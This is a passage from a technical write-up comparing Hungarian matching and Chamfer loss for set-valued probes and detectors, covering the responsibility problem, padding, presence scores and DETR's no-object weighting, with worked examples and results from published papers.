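After half a turn, u has become −u while y₁ and y₂ are back at their original values, so the last term has changed sign. Since it changes continuously, it must be zero at some angle. At that angle both pairings give a loss of at least 2, which is the loss of a probe that places both outputs at the centre of the rod, where there is no ball. Every continuous probe therefore does no better than this at some angle. A flexible MLP can confine the failure to a narrow range of angles by changing its outputs very steeply there, so its average score may still be high.

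The argument applies only if the two objects can swap places smoothly and leave the scene unchanged. If one ball is red and the other blue, the scene after a half turn is different, so the problem doesn't arise. Including earlier frames in the state might also make the two cases distinguishable. On a line, two objects can't swap places without meeting, and when they meet, it doesn't matter which output is assigned to which object.

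Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) generalize this distinction in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*. Sorting numbers is continuous, but no continuous rule can order sets of points that have two or more coordinates. Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2023), in *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets*, proved that every rule for ordering such points jumps at uncountably many sets, so the rod isn't an isolated case.

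Ordering becomes even harder with more objects. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) analyses sorting by the first coordinate, with ties broken by the next. It uses the covering number, which is the number of small regions needed to cover all the cases a network must handle. As the number of points increases, the covering number grows exponentially for sorted lists but only polynomially for the sets themselves.

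The *FSPool* paper also tested the problem on regular polygons that differed only in their rotation. A network compressed the corners into one vector, and an MLP was trained to reproduce them from it. With four corners, the outputs made the predicted jumps. With up to eight, training was slow and the errors stayed large. With 16 or more, the network produced the same set for every input, under both the Hungarian and the Chamfer loss. A polygon with n corners looks the same after 1/n of a turn, so the outputs have to change places more often as n grows. Training end to end should, if anything, have helped, because the encoder could adapt the vector to the MLP, which isn't possible when a probe reads a frozen state.

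In *Deep Set Prediction Networks* (2019), the same researchers predicted the objects in CLEVR images from a single vector. An MLP head had an average precision of 3.6% when an object counted as correct only if its shape, colour, size and material were all right. Their own head, which adjusts an initial set step by step without giving the outputs fixed roles, reached 72.8% to 85.2%, depending on the number of steps. For bounding boxes alone, the MLP did about as well as their method under a loose test and did worse under a strict one, though the paper notes that a bug makes the reported box scores too high. The researchers also trained the networks end to end, and the two heads differ in more than how they handle order, so the responsibility problem may not explain the whole gap.

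For probes, the problem mainly affects mixed states, because a small head that reads one slot at a time has no numbered roles to exchange. Dittadi and colleagues usually found that probes scored lower on a single vector than on slots. Some of that difference could come from the head rather than from missing information.

### A state that determines the positions but hides them from a linear probe

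Even on a line, where responsibility causes no trouble, a linear probe can fail on a state that contains everything. Suppose the state holds only the sum s and the product q of two positions. These are natural quantities for an order-free state, because neither changes when the objects trade places. Together they determine both positions, which are the solutions of t² − st + q = 0:

$$t = \frac{s \pm \sqrt{s^2 - 4q}}{2}.$$

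For A at 0.40 and B at 0.70, s is 1.10 and q is 0.28. The square root is then 0.30, and the formula returns 0.40 and 0.70.

A linear probe can't compute the square root. Three scenes with the same sum are enough to show this:

| Positions | Sum | Product | Distance between objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.3025 | 0 |
| 0.40 and 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.2800 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 and 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.2125 | 0.60 |

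While the sum is constant, the difference between a linear probe's two outputs changes in proportion to the product. The product falls by 0.0225 from the first scene to the second, and by three times as much from the second to the third. If the difference grows from 0 to 0.30 in the first step, it must therefore grow by 0.90 in the second, reaching 1.20 instead of the correct 0.60. Swapping the outputs only reverses the sign of the difference, so no assignment removes the error. The Hungarian loss will be above zero even though the state contains all the information needed, and an MLP probe could learn to remove almost all of this error.

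In two dimensions, even the MLP has trouble reading out the positions. If we write each position as a complex number, the balls on the rod are at z and −z, so their sum is 0 and their product is −z². As the rod makes half a turn, z² makes a full turn and returns to its starting value. The state changes smoothly and always determines both positions, but reading them out requires a square root of z², which jumps somewhere during that turn.

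### Hungarian matching against an order-free target

Alternatively, the head can predict an order-free summary instead of a list. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, using a small MLP attached to LeWorldModel during training. The target is a sum, over all similar-looking objects, of cosines and sines computed from each object's bounding box. The order of the objects doesn't affect the sum, so the loss needs no matching.

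They compared this with a fixed list of objects and with two kinds of Hungarian matching, one that chose pairs separately in every frame and one that chose them once for each sequence of four frames. The figures are the share of planning tasks that the finished world model solved:

| Target for the head | Push-T | Robot and cube | Three moving balls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed list, no matching | 94.8% | 66.0% | 76.8% |
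| Hungarian, every frame | 96.4% | 65.2% | 1.7% |
| Hungarian, every sequence | 94.4% | 64.0% | 2.6% |
| Order-free sum | 95.2% | 70.0% | 81.2% |

In the last task, the planner must steer a red ball to a target while three other balls bounce around. LeWorldModel solved under 3% of these tasks without the extra head, so Hungarian matching removed the head's whole benefit.

In this experiment the head's gradients also trained the encoder, so the result doesn't mean that a matched probe would fail on a frozen state. The fixed list may also have been a better target than it looks. When Zhu and colleagues later trained ordinary MLP probes on the frozen encoder from plain LeWorldModel, the squared error for the three bouncing balls, each predicted under its own number, was 0.09 times the variance of their positions. If nothing in a frame had indicated which ball was which, the best guess for each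 would have been the average of the three, with an error of roughly two thirds of the variance. The probes could evidently recover much of the numbering. The paper doesn't explain why matching failed, but if matching covered the red ball along with the others, it may have discarded the information about which ball the planner controls.

### ProbeAct: a matched probe on a robot controller

*ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, June 2026) gives a complete example of a Hungarian loss on a frozen model. The researchers probed OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The model often fails when the camera, the lighting or the starting positions change. The researchers wanted to know whether it still represents the objects' positions in such cases, and to use that information to correct its movements.

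The probe reads layer 8 of the model, where the front camera's image occupies a 16 × 16 grid of tokens. The program averages this down to a 4 × 4 grid of vectors with 4,096 numbers each. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, reduces these 65,536 numbers to 1,024. An MLP with hidden layers of 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256 units then outputs K three-dimensional positions, each with a presence score between 0 and 1. The program discards positions that score below 0.5.

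The training loss for N frames is

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_{\sigma}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{M_n}\big\lVert \hat{p}^{(n)}_{\sigma(i)}-p^{(n)}_i\big\rVert^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{BCE}\big(c^{(n)}_{\sigma(i)},\,m_i\big)\right].$$

The first sum is the squared position error over the Mₙ objects in frame n. In the second, BCE is the binary cross-entropy between an output's presence score c and the value m, which is 1 for a real object and 0 for an entry added to pad the list to length K. The minimum covers both sums, so matching and training minimize the same quantity.

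The weight β therefore affects the pairing. Matching an output with presence score c to a real object instead of to padding changes its cross-entropy by log((1 − c)/c), which is 0 for c = 0.5 and −2.2 for c = 0.9. The confident output thus has an advantage of 2.2β over the undecided one. If positions are in metres, an error of 10 centimetres adds only 0.01 to the loss. Unless β is very small, confidence then largely determines which outputs are matched to real objects, and position determines which object each of them gets.

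The researchers collected 50,000 pairs of hidden states and object positions by running the robot controller in a simulator, and trained the probe on them for 200 epochs. They repeated this with other layers and other ways of condensing the tokens. The table shows R² on separate validation data, after matching outputs to objects:

| Layer | 4 × 4 image grid | Average of image tokens | Last token | Average of instruction tokens |
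| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.968 | 0.926 | 0.815 | 0.869 |
| 16 | 0.947 | 0.919 | 0.877 | 0.894 |
| 28 | 0.934 | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.914 |

The grid was best at every layer tested, which suggests that the probe uses the image's layout. But the grid's lead over a plain average is modest and shrinks in later layers.

They also measured errors in centimetres over 300 episodes in which they had changed the arrangement of the objects. For each episode, they compared the target object's true position with the probe's estimate and with the place where the robot first closed its gripper:

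| Episodes | Probe error | Gripper error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 6.9 cm | 23.6 cm |
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

The paper's text gives the probe's error in failed episodes as 12.4 cm instead of 10.4 cm. With either figure, the probe's estimate was much closer to the object than the gripper was, which supports the researchers' view that the model often encodes the object's position and then moves to the wrong place. However, the probe's error was at least three times as large in failed episodes as in successful ones, so the position information, or the probe's ability to read it, was also worse. An error of 10 cm is large for picking up a small object.

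The full system adds rules for detecting failed grasps and a filter that steers the arm away from places where it has failed repeatedly. It raised the success rate on the LIBERO-plus benchmark from 69.6% to 74.1%. That gain depends on all the components, so it doesn't measure the probe's accuracy.

### Which output is which object in the next frame

*ProbeAct*'s loss treats each frame separately, so output k may describe different objects in different frames. This doesn't affect a score computed frame by frame, but the robot needs to track each object across frames. To confirm a grasp, the system checks that the object has risen with the gripper. If outputs 1 and 2 swapped objects between frames, a mug still standing on the table could appear to have moved.

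The researchers solve this with a second round of Hungarian matching, between frames. The program keeps a list of tracks, each with an object's last known position, and assigns the new outputs to them in the way that minimizes the total distance moved. If the tracks are at 0.40 and 0.70, and the next frame gives 0.68 from output 1 and 0.43 from output 2, the first track continues with output 2 and the second with output 1. The program rejects any match that would require an object to move faster than the greatest plausible speed, and starts a new track for the unmatched output. The tracking happens after training and doesn't change the probe.

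Matching by distance alone can mix up objects that pass close to each other. Suppose one object moves from 0.50 to 0.59 while another moves from 0.60 to 0.51. The true movements add up to 0.18, but the match with the smallest total distance connects 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.60 to 0.59, for a total of 0.02. Both positions are still correct but the identities are swapped, so a position score for single frames can't detect the mistake.

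Dedicated trackers use more information. *HDST-GNN* (2026), which tracks objects in drone video, learns features that place a detection close to its own track and away from others. It first matches detections with a confidence of at least 0.6 to all tracks, then tries to match the remaining detections to the unmatched tracks. A probe that predicts colour or shape could similarly compare them between frames, although that wouldn't help with identical objects.

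## Nearest-neighbour matching: the Chamfer loss and how its results differ

Under the Hungarian loss, two outputs can't share an object, so the program has to settle all the pairs in a scene together. The Chamfer loss drops that rule. It compares each output with its nearest object and each object with its nearest output, and adds up the distances:

$$L_C(\hat{Y}, Y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min_{m}\, c(\hat{y}_k, y_m) \;+\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \min_{k}\, c(\hat{y}_k, y_m),$$

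where c is again the error between one output and one object. The first sum grows when an output is far from every object, and the second grows when an object has no output near it. The first sum alone would make a useless loss, because a probe could put every output on the same object at no cost.

The program finds each minimum separately by scanning one row or column of the cost matrix. The computation grows with K × M, runs easily in parallel, and needs no special treatment when K and M differ. Zhang sums squared distances, while other papers average unsquared ones, so Chamfer values from different papers are rarely comparable.

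### The two-object example again

With objects A at 0.40 and B at 0.70 and outputs p1 = 0.50 and p2 = 0.10, the absolute errors are the same as before:

| | A (0.40) | B (0.70) | Nearest object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p1 (0.50) | 0.10 | 0.20 | A, at 0.10 |
| p2 (0.10) | 0.30 | 0.60 | A, at 0.30 |
| Nearest output | p1, at 0.10 | p1, at 0.20 | |

A is the nearest object to both outputs, and p1 is the nearest output to both objects. The outputs' distances to their nearest objects add up to 0.40, and the objects' distances to their nearest outputs add up to 0.30, so the Chamfer loss is 0.70.

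The Hungarian loss for the same outputs was 0.50. When there are as many outputs as objects, the Chamfer loss can't exceed twice the Hungarian loss, because the nearest object is never farther away than the assigned one. But the Hungarian loss can be very large even when the Chamfer loss is close to zero, and this causes most of the problems with the Chamfer loss.

The two losses also train the probe differently. Squaring the errors doesn't change the nearest neighbours, and each comparison adds twice the signed distance to the gradient of the output it involves. Output p1 takes part in three comparisons. Its nearest object is A, which contributes +0.20. It is also the nearest output to A, which contributes another +0.20, and to B, which contributes −0.40.

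| Output | Gradient, Hungarian loss | Gradient, Chamfer loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p1 = 0.50 | −0.40 (moves up towards B) | 0 (stays where it is) |
| p2 = 0.10 | −0.60 (moves up towards A) | −0.60 (moves up towards A) |

Suppose again that the outputs can move freely, by 0.1 times the gradient at each step. Under the Hungarian loss they end up at 0.70 and 0.40, which is correct. Under the Chamfer loss, p1 stays at 0.50 while p2 climbs. After five steps, p2 becomes A's nearest output. p1 is still pulled down towards A, its nearest object, and up towards B, whose nearest output is still p1. These pulls balance at 0.55, midway between A and B, and p1 approaches that point without passing it. The final outputs are 0.55 and 0.40, so neither reaches B.

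p1 can easily escape this trap, because just past the midpoint B becomes its nearest object and both pulls then lead to 0.70. Most training methods have some momentum, or noise from random batches of data, which would often carry p1 past the midpoint. The Hungarian loss has no such trap in this example because it assigns B to p1 from the start.

### Copies cost nothing

In *Deep Set Prediction Networks*, Zhang and colleagues point out that the Chamfer loss between the lists [a, a, b] and [a, b, b] is zero, because every element of each list has an exact copy in the other. The loss can be zero even when the lists differ in length, as with [1, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 2, 2], an example from Zhang's thesis. The Chamfer loss treats both lists as sets in the mathematical sense, in which repeating an element changes nothing.

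No two objects in a scene have exactly the same position, but a probe that predicts only other properties will often have identical targets. For example, the Shapestacks probes predicted only shape and colour, and a scene might contain three red cubes and one blue ball. If a probe predicted one red cube and three blue balls for that scene, its Chamfer loss would be zero, while the Hungarian loss would penalise it for two wrong objects.

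Positions don't remove the problem when objects are close together. Suppose the objects are at 0.20, 0.22 and 0.90, and the outputs are at 0.21, 0.90 and 0.90. With squared errors, the Chamfer loss is only 0.0003, because the output at 0.21 is within 0.01 of both nearby objects. The Hungarian loss is 0.4625, nearly all of it from the second output at 0.90, which must be matched to the object at 0.22. The outputs give only two distinct positions for three objects. If a frozen state blurred neighbouring objects into one, a probe trained and scored with the Chamfer loss could look almost perfect on it.

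### Padding makes many wrong answers free

Kosiorek, Kim and Rezende (2020), in *Conditional Set Generation with Transformers*, showed that the Chamfer loss fails more systematically when the list of objects includes padding. Suppose the padded list has N distinct objects and P identical "nothing here" entries, and the probe outputs N + P predictions. The loss is exactly zero when every prediction matches an entry in the list and each distinct entry is predicted at least once. The remaining P − 1 predictions can therefore duplicate real objects without increasing the loss.

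The first sum is zero if every output equals some entry in the list, and the second is zero if every entry has an output equal to it. Since the P padding entries are identical, a single "nothing here" output matches all of them. N + 1 outputs are therefore enough to match the N objects and the padding, and the other P − 1 can each copy any object or the padding while the loss stays at zero.

With two objects and two padding entries, one output is free, and it has three choices:

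| The four outputs | Number of objects they report |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, nothing, nothing | 2 |
| A, A, B, nothing | 3 |
| A, B, B, nothing | 3 |

In general each of the P − 1 free outputs takes one of N + 1 values, and the order of the outputs doesn't matter. The number of different zero-loss answers is therefore the number of ways to choose P − 1 items from N + 1 kinds with repetition allowed:

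$$\binom{(N+1)+(P-1)-1}{P-1} = \binom{N+P-1}{P-1}.$$

For N = 2 and P = 2 this gives 3, as in the table. For a scene of six objects and a probe with ten outputs, it gives 84. Only one of the 84 answers contains six objects, and the others contain seven, eight or nine.

The formula that Kosiorek and colleagues print is different. In the notation used here, it is

$$\binom{N+1}{P-1}.$$

For N = 2, the printed formula also gives 3 when P = 2, but it still gives 3 when P = 3, where the correct number is 6. The two free outputs can then be A and A, A and B, B and B, A and nothing, B and nothing, or nothing twice. For P = 5 the formula gives 0 instead of 15. This is probably a typesetting error, because mathematicians sometimes use the same symbol with doubled brackets to count choices with repetition, and the formula is correct if read that way. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion,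 since the zero-loss answers do range in size from N to N + P − 1.

Presence scores don't fix this. An output that copies an object also copies its presence score, so it is marked as a real object and the Chamfer loss doesn't penalise it. The Hungarian loss matches each padding entry to a different output, so exactly P outputs have to indicate that no object is present.

When the outputs are still imprecise, as in any real training run, using the free outputs to copy objects probably lowers the loss more than using them as padding. An extra output among the objects may land closer to one of them than any existing output and so reduce the second sum, while an extra "nothing here" output doesn't reduce it once another output has covered the padding. If so, training would tend towards predicting sets with too many objects.

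### Results on handwritten digits

Kosiorek and colleagues found output sets that were too large when they used the Chamfer loss to train networks on sets of points made from images of handwritten digits. Each network had to compress a set into a vector and then reproduce the points from it. One was DSPN, the step-by-step network from *Deep Set Prediction Networks*, which gives each point a presence score. Another, C-DSPN, was the same network with a separate head that predicts the number of points. Their own network, TSPN, also has such a head, and it uses a transformer to turn random starting points into the output set.

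| Network | Chamfer loss (in units of 10⁻⁵) | Error in the number of points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DSPN | 8.2 | 165 |
| C-DSPN | 8.92 | 0.3 |
| TSPN | 5.42 | 0.8 |

The errors in the last column are root-mean-square errors. DSPN predicted 323 points for almost every digit, close to the maximum of 342, although the smallest sets in this collection have only 32. A wider version of DSPN, with as many parameters as TSPN, still had an error of 182, so lack of capacity wasn't the cause.

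The two DSPN networks have nearly equal Chamfer losses, and the one whose output is off by 165 points has the slightly lower loss. Comparing them on the Chamfer loss alone would therefore not reveal this error in the number of points.

TSPN had a lower Chamfer loss than both and counted almost as well as C-DSPN. It could also produce sets of up to 1,000 points on request, far more than in training, whereas C-DSPN got much worse when the requested size differed even slightly from the input size. These results are better evidence about the transformer than about the loss, since all the networks used the same loss.

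The free outputs can also end up on the padding. In *Deep Set Prediction Networks*, Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP head on the same digits, again with the Chamfer loss. Many outputs got stuck predicting the padding entry, which was zero in every coordinate, and the digits came out too sparse. They found it crucial to add 1 to the head's presence scores so that untrained outputs start near "present". For their object experiments, which used the Hungarian loss, they noted that including the presence score in the target did no harm. Most probes also use an MLP to read a single vector, so a Chamfer-trained probe could plausibly count too many or too few objects, depending on its initial outputs.

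None of this compares the two losses directly. Zhang, Burghouts and Snoek (2020), in *Set Prediction without Imposing Structure as Conditional Density Estimation*, did so on the digits. They report DSPN's results with each training loss, scored by both losses, in units of 10⁻⁴:

| Training loss | Chamfer score | Hungarian score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chamfer | 0.9 | 1600.2 |
| Hungarian | 2.8 | 3.2 |

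The network trained with the Chamfer loss is three times better on the Chamfer score and 500 times worse on the Hungarian score. Much of the 1600 probably comes from errors in the number of points, because every surplus point must be matched with a padding entry that has the opposite presence score. The 0.9 is from the original DSPN paper and the other three figures are from runs of that paper's code, but small differences in set-up can't explain a factor of 500.

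Zhang, Burghouts and Snoek found Hungarian training less stable than Chamfer training on this task. It reconstructed shapes less well, but reproduced the number and density of the points more faithfully. In their other synthetic tests, in which several answers were equally valid, each loss did better on one of two datasets.

### Results on objects in CLEVR

CLEVR images contain at most ten objects, so they are closer to what a set-valued probe has to handle. The usual measure for boxes is average precision at a given overlap (IoU). Under AP50, a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. AP90 raises this threshold to 0.9.

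| Network | Training loss | AP50 | AP90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSPN | Chamfer | 67.7 | 7.4 |
| C-DSPN | Chamfer | 71.6 | 10.8 |
| TSPN | Chamfer | 81.2 | 20.7 |
| MLP head | Hungarian | 87.6 | 0.1 |
| DSPN | Hungarian | 94.0 | 16.0 |

The first three rows are from Kosiorek and colleagues, and the last two are corrected figures from the appendix of *Deep Set Prediction Networks*. Zhang, Burghouts and Snoek list both the 67.7 and the 94.0 in their own table and describe a large discrepancy between the two losses.

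The two scores differ in more than the loss. Kosiorek and colleagues wrote their own implementation of DSPN and trained it for 200 epochs instead of the original 100, at a tenth of the original learning rate. They also attribute the 67.7 to DSPN and 71.6 to C-DSPN, while Zhang, Burghouts and Snoek label the 67.7 row C-DSPN. The gap to 94.0 is 26 points if the first label is right and 22 if the proper comparison is with 71.6. Kosiorek and colleagues warn that their results aren't directly comparable with the original ones, but they too attribute the better scores to the Hungarian loss and expected TSPN to improve with it.

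The MLP row supports them to some extent. A plain MLP head with the Hungarian loss had a higher AP50 than every Chamfer-trained network in the table, including TSPN, which is far more elaborate and trained for 1,200 epochs. At the strict threshold the order reverses, and TSPN has the highest AP90 of all. So the Chamfer loss doesn't seem to prevent a network from placing boxes precisely. It is weaker at the loose threshold, where networks lose points mainly for missed objects and for spurious or duplicate boxes.

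The errors in object count are consistent with this interpretation. The root-mean-square error in the number of objects was 2.53 for DSPN, 1.74 for C-DSPN and 0.58 for TSPN, and the models rank in the same order by AP50. DSPN's error is large given that the scenes contain at most ten objects.

The researchers trained all these networks end to end rather than on frozen states. The reasoning about copies and padding concerns only the outputs, so it also applies to probes, but the size of the effect may be quite different.

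### Comparisons from 2026

Direct comparisons are still scarce. Cho, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *3D Oral Modelling with Improved Vertex Distribution Using Matching-Based Learning*, reconstruct an upper jaw as a point cloud from ten images. Their earlier network used the Chamfer loss as its main loss, and its predicted points bunched together where the true points were dense, leaving other regions almost empty. In the new network, they replaced the Chamfer loss with Hungarian matching and added a penalty for points too close together.

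| Share of points within the allowed distance | Chamfer version | Hungarian version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each predicted point against its nearest true point | 77.49% | 68.02% |
| One-to-one pairs | 8.61% | 35.71% |

The new network is worse by the nearest-point measure but four times better by the one-to-one measure. The one-to-one figures are averages over ten jaws, and the new network did better on every jaw. The nearest-point measure is even more lenient than the Chamfer loss because it doesn't penalise true points that have no prediction nearby, so a network can score well by crowding its points into the dense regions.

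It is hard to say how much of the change is due to matching, because the new version also outputs 25,000 points instead of 50,000, has the extra penalty, and ignores pairs that are already close enough. Because of memory limits, Cho and colleagues match only a sample of 5,000 points at each training step, and they compute the one-to-one score on samples of the same size. Two random samples of the same surface don't line up exactly, so even a perfect network would score below 100% on it.

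A second study has sets as small as those of most probes. Valeh, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Single molecule localization microscopy challenge*, simulate a microscope that locates fluorescent molecules as they blink on and off over as many as 10,000 frames. A sequence model reads the scattered detections and condenses them into one vector, from which a three-layer MLP outputs the positions of the molecules. There are seven molecules in one dataset and nine in the other, and the number is fixed, so there is no padding. The researchers trained with the Chamfer loss but selected the best version of each model by its Hungarian error, the average distance between one-to-one pairs. Two models on the seven-molecule data show why that was sensible:

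| Model | Chamfer loss | Hungarian error | Molecules found within 20 nm | Error for those found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S5, small | 0.0442 | 34.2 nm | 72.2% | 6.0 nm |
| Mamba-2, large | 0.0435 | 41.0 nm | 67.7% | 5.3 nm |

The Mamba-2 model has a slightly lower Chamfer loss but a 20% higher Hungarian error. It finds fewer molecules but locates them more precisely, and in the Chamfer loss the greater precision offsets the missed molecules. On the nine-molecule data, the small versions of both models had the same Chamfer loss, 0.0520, but Hungarian errors of 42.9 and 39.5 nm. The two measures still agreed on the best model for that data.

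Valeh and colleagues say that a one-to-one assignment suits their task better, but that they avoided it in training because of the computation it requires. This is a fairly weak reason, since with nine molecules the cost matrix has only 81 entries, although training would require solving 80,000 of these assignment problems per epoch.

Work on frozen models has mostly used one-to-one matching from the start. *FILTR* (Martinez and Ovsjanikov, 2026) reads persistence diagrams out of frozen encoders for 3D point clouds. A persistence diagram is a set that lists the holes in a shape and the scales at which each one appears and disappears. The decoder is much larger than a typical probe, with 5.7 million trainable parameters and 250 outputs. Training it with Hungarian matching and presence scores took nine hours on one GPU, so the running time of the Hungarian algorithm need not be an obstacle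 even at 250 outputs.

Neither *FILTR* nor the matching comparison by Zhu and colleagues includes a Chamfer-trained version, so it is unknown whether nearest-neighbour matching would have failed on the three bouncing balls as Hungarian matching did.

### Where the Chamfer loss still makes sense

In some tasks, the number of elements in the set is not meaningful. If a scanner samples a thousand points from the surface of a chair, another scan of the same chair will contain a thousand different points. The predicted points only need to lie on the surface and cover all of it, and the two sums of the Chamfer loss roughly measure these two properties.

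Speed is also a stronger reason to use the Chamfer loss when sets are large. Kosiorek and colleagues recommend it for large sets and the Hungarian loss for small ones. For very large sets, even comparing every pair of points is slow. *Even Faster Algorithm for the Chamfer Distance* (2025) gives a randomised method that estimates the distance to within a chosen percentage, in time that grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

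*LiFlow* (2026), a current example, fills in the missing parts of street scenes recorded by LiDAR, a laser scanner that produces point clouds. It does this by moving starting points to where surfaces should be. Its basic training pairs each starting point with the nearest true point, so several can move to the same target and leave gaps. The paper adds a Chamfer loss to spread the points over the whole scene. The second sum in that loss helps fill the gaps, since a true point with nothing near it pulls the closest predicted point towards it. The paper's claim that this assures a point-wise matching is too strong, because predicted points can still share a target.

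Martinez and Ovsjanikov offer a theoretical reason for using the Chamfer loss on shapes. The encoders they study learned by reconstructing point clouds with this loss. For two clouds of N points each, let CD be the Chamfer distance with averages in place of sums. The Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any point in either cloud and its nearest neighbour in the other, then satisfies

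$$d_H \le N \cdot \mathrm{CD},$$

because no single gap can exceed the sum of all the gaps. A known theorem says that the holes recorded in the persistence diagrams can't shift by more than the Hausdorff distance. A small enough Chamfer loss therefore guarantees that the reconstruction has nearly the same holes as the original. The guarantee is loose for large N, since with 1,024 points an average gap of 0.001 permits a worst gap of about 1. It also has no bearing on counting, as duplicate points don't affect the holes in a shape.

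A probe for objects seldom meets these conditions. It usually has to indicate how many objects there are, and it has few enough outputs for the Hungarian algorithm to run quickly. If every scene has the same known number of distinct objects, and the probe has one output for each and no padding, the Chamfer loss is zero only for the correct answer. The probe could then use it, but would still risk the midpoint trap and gain very little speed.

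The two losses can also be combined by using the Chamfer loss inside the cost matrix. The detector in *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) finds ships, vehicles and similar objects in aerial images and describes each one by a tilted box. The four corners of a box have no natural order, so the matching cost includes the Chamfer distance between the corners of the predicted box and those of the true box. The Hungarian algorithm then decides which prediction goes with which object. Every box has exactly four distinct corners, so miscounting isn't a concern. The paper's reason for this choice is that a common alternative, which treats each box as a bell-shaped distribution, gives a distance of zero between two squares that differ only in angle. The Chamfer distance does reflect the difference, since turning a square with sides of length 1 by 45 degrees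 about its centre puts each corner 0.54 from the nearest original corner.

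## Varying numbers of objects: no-object padding and presence scores

When a scene has fewer objects than the probe has outputs, the probe must also indicate which outputs to ignore. One-to-one matching against a padded list trains the probe to do this better than the Chamfer loss. But several settings determine how strongly training pushes a surplus output to report no object. These are easy to copy from the DETR detector of Carion and colleagues but harder to justify for a small probe.

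### The DETR loss term by term

DETR emits 100 outputs for every image. Each output is a box plus a list of category probabilities, including one for "no object". An output's presence score is one minus that probability. COCO images contain seven objects on average, and no training image has more than 63, so DETR's training code pads each image's list of objects to 100 entries with "no object".

The cost of pairing output k with object m is

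$$C(k,m)= -\hat p_k(c_m) + 5\,\lVert \hat b_k-b_m\rVert_1 + 2\,L_{\text{iou}}(\hat b_k,b_m),$$

where the first term is the probability that the output gives to the object's true category, and the other two compare the predicted box with the true one. Pairing any output with padding costs zero, whatever the output contains. Padding therefore has no effect on the matching. The program finds the cheapest set of partners for the real objects, and the leftover outputs go to the padding.

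The second box term corrects a weakness of plain overlap (IoU), which is zero for all boxes that don't touch and so gives no gradient. If B is the smallest box that contains both boxes and U is the area they cover together,

$$L_{\text{iou}} = 1 - \text{IoU} + \frac{|B \setminus U|}{|B|}.$$

For two unit squares side by side, this loss falls from 1.33 to 1.20 as the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.5, so minimising it moves them closer together. A probe that predicts only centres doesn't need this term.

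Once the program has chosen the pairs σ, the training loss is

$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\log \hat p_k(c_{\sigma(k)}) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k:\,\sigma(k)\ \text{real}} \Big[5\,\lVert \hat b_k-b_{\sigma(k)}\rVert_1 + 2\,L_{\text{iou}}\Big].$$

The weight w is 1 for an output paired with a real object and 0.1 for one paired with padding. M is the number of objects in the whole batch, so a box error counts the same whether the object is alone in its image or one of sixty. (According to the paper's appendix, the category terms are also divided by M.) An output paired with padding has no box term, so the loss does not constrain its box.

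The earlier scene with A at 0.40 and B at 0.70 shows the terms at work. Suppose there is only one category of object and the probe predicts only positions, with three outputs. The cheapest matching pairs p1 with A and p3 with B:

| Output | Position | Presence score | Partner | Presence term | Position term, before dividing by 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p1 | 0.50 | 0.9 | A | 0.11 | 0.50 |
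| p2 | 0.10 | 0.8 | padding | 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.16 | none |
| p3 | 0.65 | 0.2 | B | 1.61 | 0.25 |

Outputs p2 and p3 are equally wrong about presence, because one gives a probability of 0.8 to an object that isn't there and the other gives 0.2 to an object that is. But the missed object adds ten times as much to the loss as the false detection.

### Why "no object" gets a tenth of the weight

Carion and colleagues say the weight accounts for class imbalance. With 100 outputs and seven objects, 93 outputs are matched to padding. If an untrained head gives every output a presence score of 0.5, each output contributes a gradient of size 0.5 with respect to its raw score, before the sigmoid turns that score into a probability. The gradients from the 93 padding outputs add up to 46.5 towards "no object", while those from the other seven add up to 3.5 towards "object". A weight of 0.1 reduces the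 46.5 to 4.65, which nearly balances the 3.5.

A probe usually has far fewer outputs to spare. For CLEVR scenes, which contain 6.2 objects on average, ten outputs are enough:

| Setting | Objects to empty outputs | After weighting by 0.1 | Weight that would balance them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 outputs, 7 objects | 7 to 93 | 7 to 9.3 | 0.075 |
| 10 outputs, 6.2 objects | 6.2 to 3.8 | 6.2 to 0.38 | 1.63 |

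In the second case, the objects already outnumber the empty outputs, and DETR's weight increases this mild imbalance to 16 to 1. Following DETR's reasoning rather than using its specific weight would mean giving the empty outputs more weight than the objects.

Some probes do have far more empty outputs than objects. A probe with one output and one presence score for each of the 69 slots in the slot model SPACE would have more than ten empty outputs per object, and a no-object weight well below 1 might help it early in training.

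### What the weight does to presence scores

The weight also changes what a presence score means. Suppose that, given everything the probe can read from the state, an output's partner is a real object with probability p. If the output reports a presence score s, its expected loss is

$$-p\log s - w(1-p)\log(1-s).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/s = w(1 − p)/(1 − s), and therefore

$$s^{*}=\frac{p}{p+w(1-p)}.$$

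With w = 1, the best score is p itself. With w = 0.1, the odds of presence implied by the best score are ten times too high. The best score exceeds 0.5 whenever p is greater than w/(1 + w), which is about 0.09 for w = 0.1. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a probe trained with this weight will therefore report an object even when it is 90% likely to be absent.

*An End-to-End Transformer Model for 3D Object Detection* (Misra, Girdhar and Joulin, 2021) describes 3DETR, which finds furniture in 3D scans. Its loss uses a weight of 0.2 for background and 0.8 for the object categories, a ratio of 0.25, which differs from DETR's.

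| True probability p | Best score, w = 1 | Best score, w = 0.25 | Best score, w = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
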